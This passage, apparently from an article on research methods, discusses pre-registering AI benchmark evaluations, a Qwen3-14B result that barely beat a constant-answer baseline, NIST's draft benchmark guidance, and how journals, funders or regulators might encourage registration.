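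Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, in a 2023 dialogue, raise the possibility that pre-registration would push language research towards confirming hypotheses and make researchers less willing to take risks. Vaccaro accepts that many important findings about models came from unplanned exploration, and in her template she only asks researchers to label it. Exploratory findings can also become hypotheses for later studies. After their search had raised Qwen3-14B to about 54%, Xu and Chen noticed that always giving the same answer could have scored 53.9%. The model had mostly learned to give the common answer. They reported this as a descriptive finding because they hadn't planned it as a main test, then registered a comparison with a fixed answer as a hypothesis in their next study. The searched harnesses beat the fixed answer on one of the new benchmarks.

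Any single registered analysis is somewhat arbitrary, since other reasonable choices might give different answers. Vaccaro suggests that researchers register a set of models, prompts and settings, and a rule for combining the results, then report every result. This suits a team that wants to know how general a finding is. It takes more resources, and a team making a release decision still needs to say in advance which combined result would change its decision.

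### What outside bodies ask for

The US government's main guidance on running benchmarks is voluntary and apparently still unfinished. In January 2026, NIST announced a first public draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's list of announcements showed no final version by early December, but this is weak evidence because the list doesn't clearly show the draft either.

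The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment submitted from Princeton University, the draft's first two practices are to define clear objectives and then to select benchmarks that meet them, the same order as in the skeleton above. NIST's announcement mentions neither pre-registration nor simulation. In November 2026, NIST also published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft on measuring how much advanced AI helps people carry out tasks, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

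Other requirements concern the quality of evaluations or how developers report them. Carro and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations of systemic risks. STREAM, a standard published in 2025, covers how developers describe chemical and biological evaluations in the reports they release with their models. Better reports make it easier to see what a developer did, but a reader can't tell from a report alone whether the developer chose the analysis before or after seeing the scores.

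Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why not. She also suggests that funding agencies consider making registration a condition of their grants, as some already do for clinical trials. Neither measure would apply to a company that tests its own model and publishes the results on its website. Pressure to register those evaluations would have to come from regulators or from customers who refuse to rely on unregistered results.
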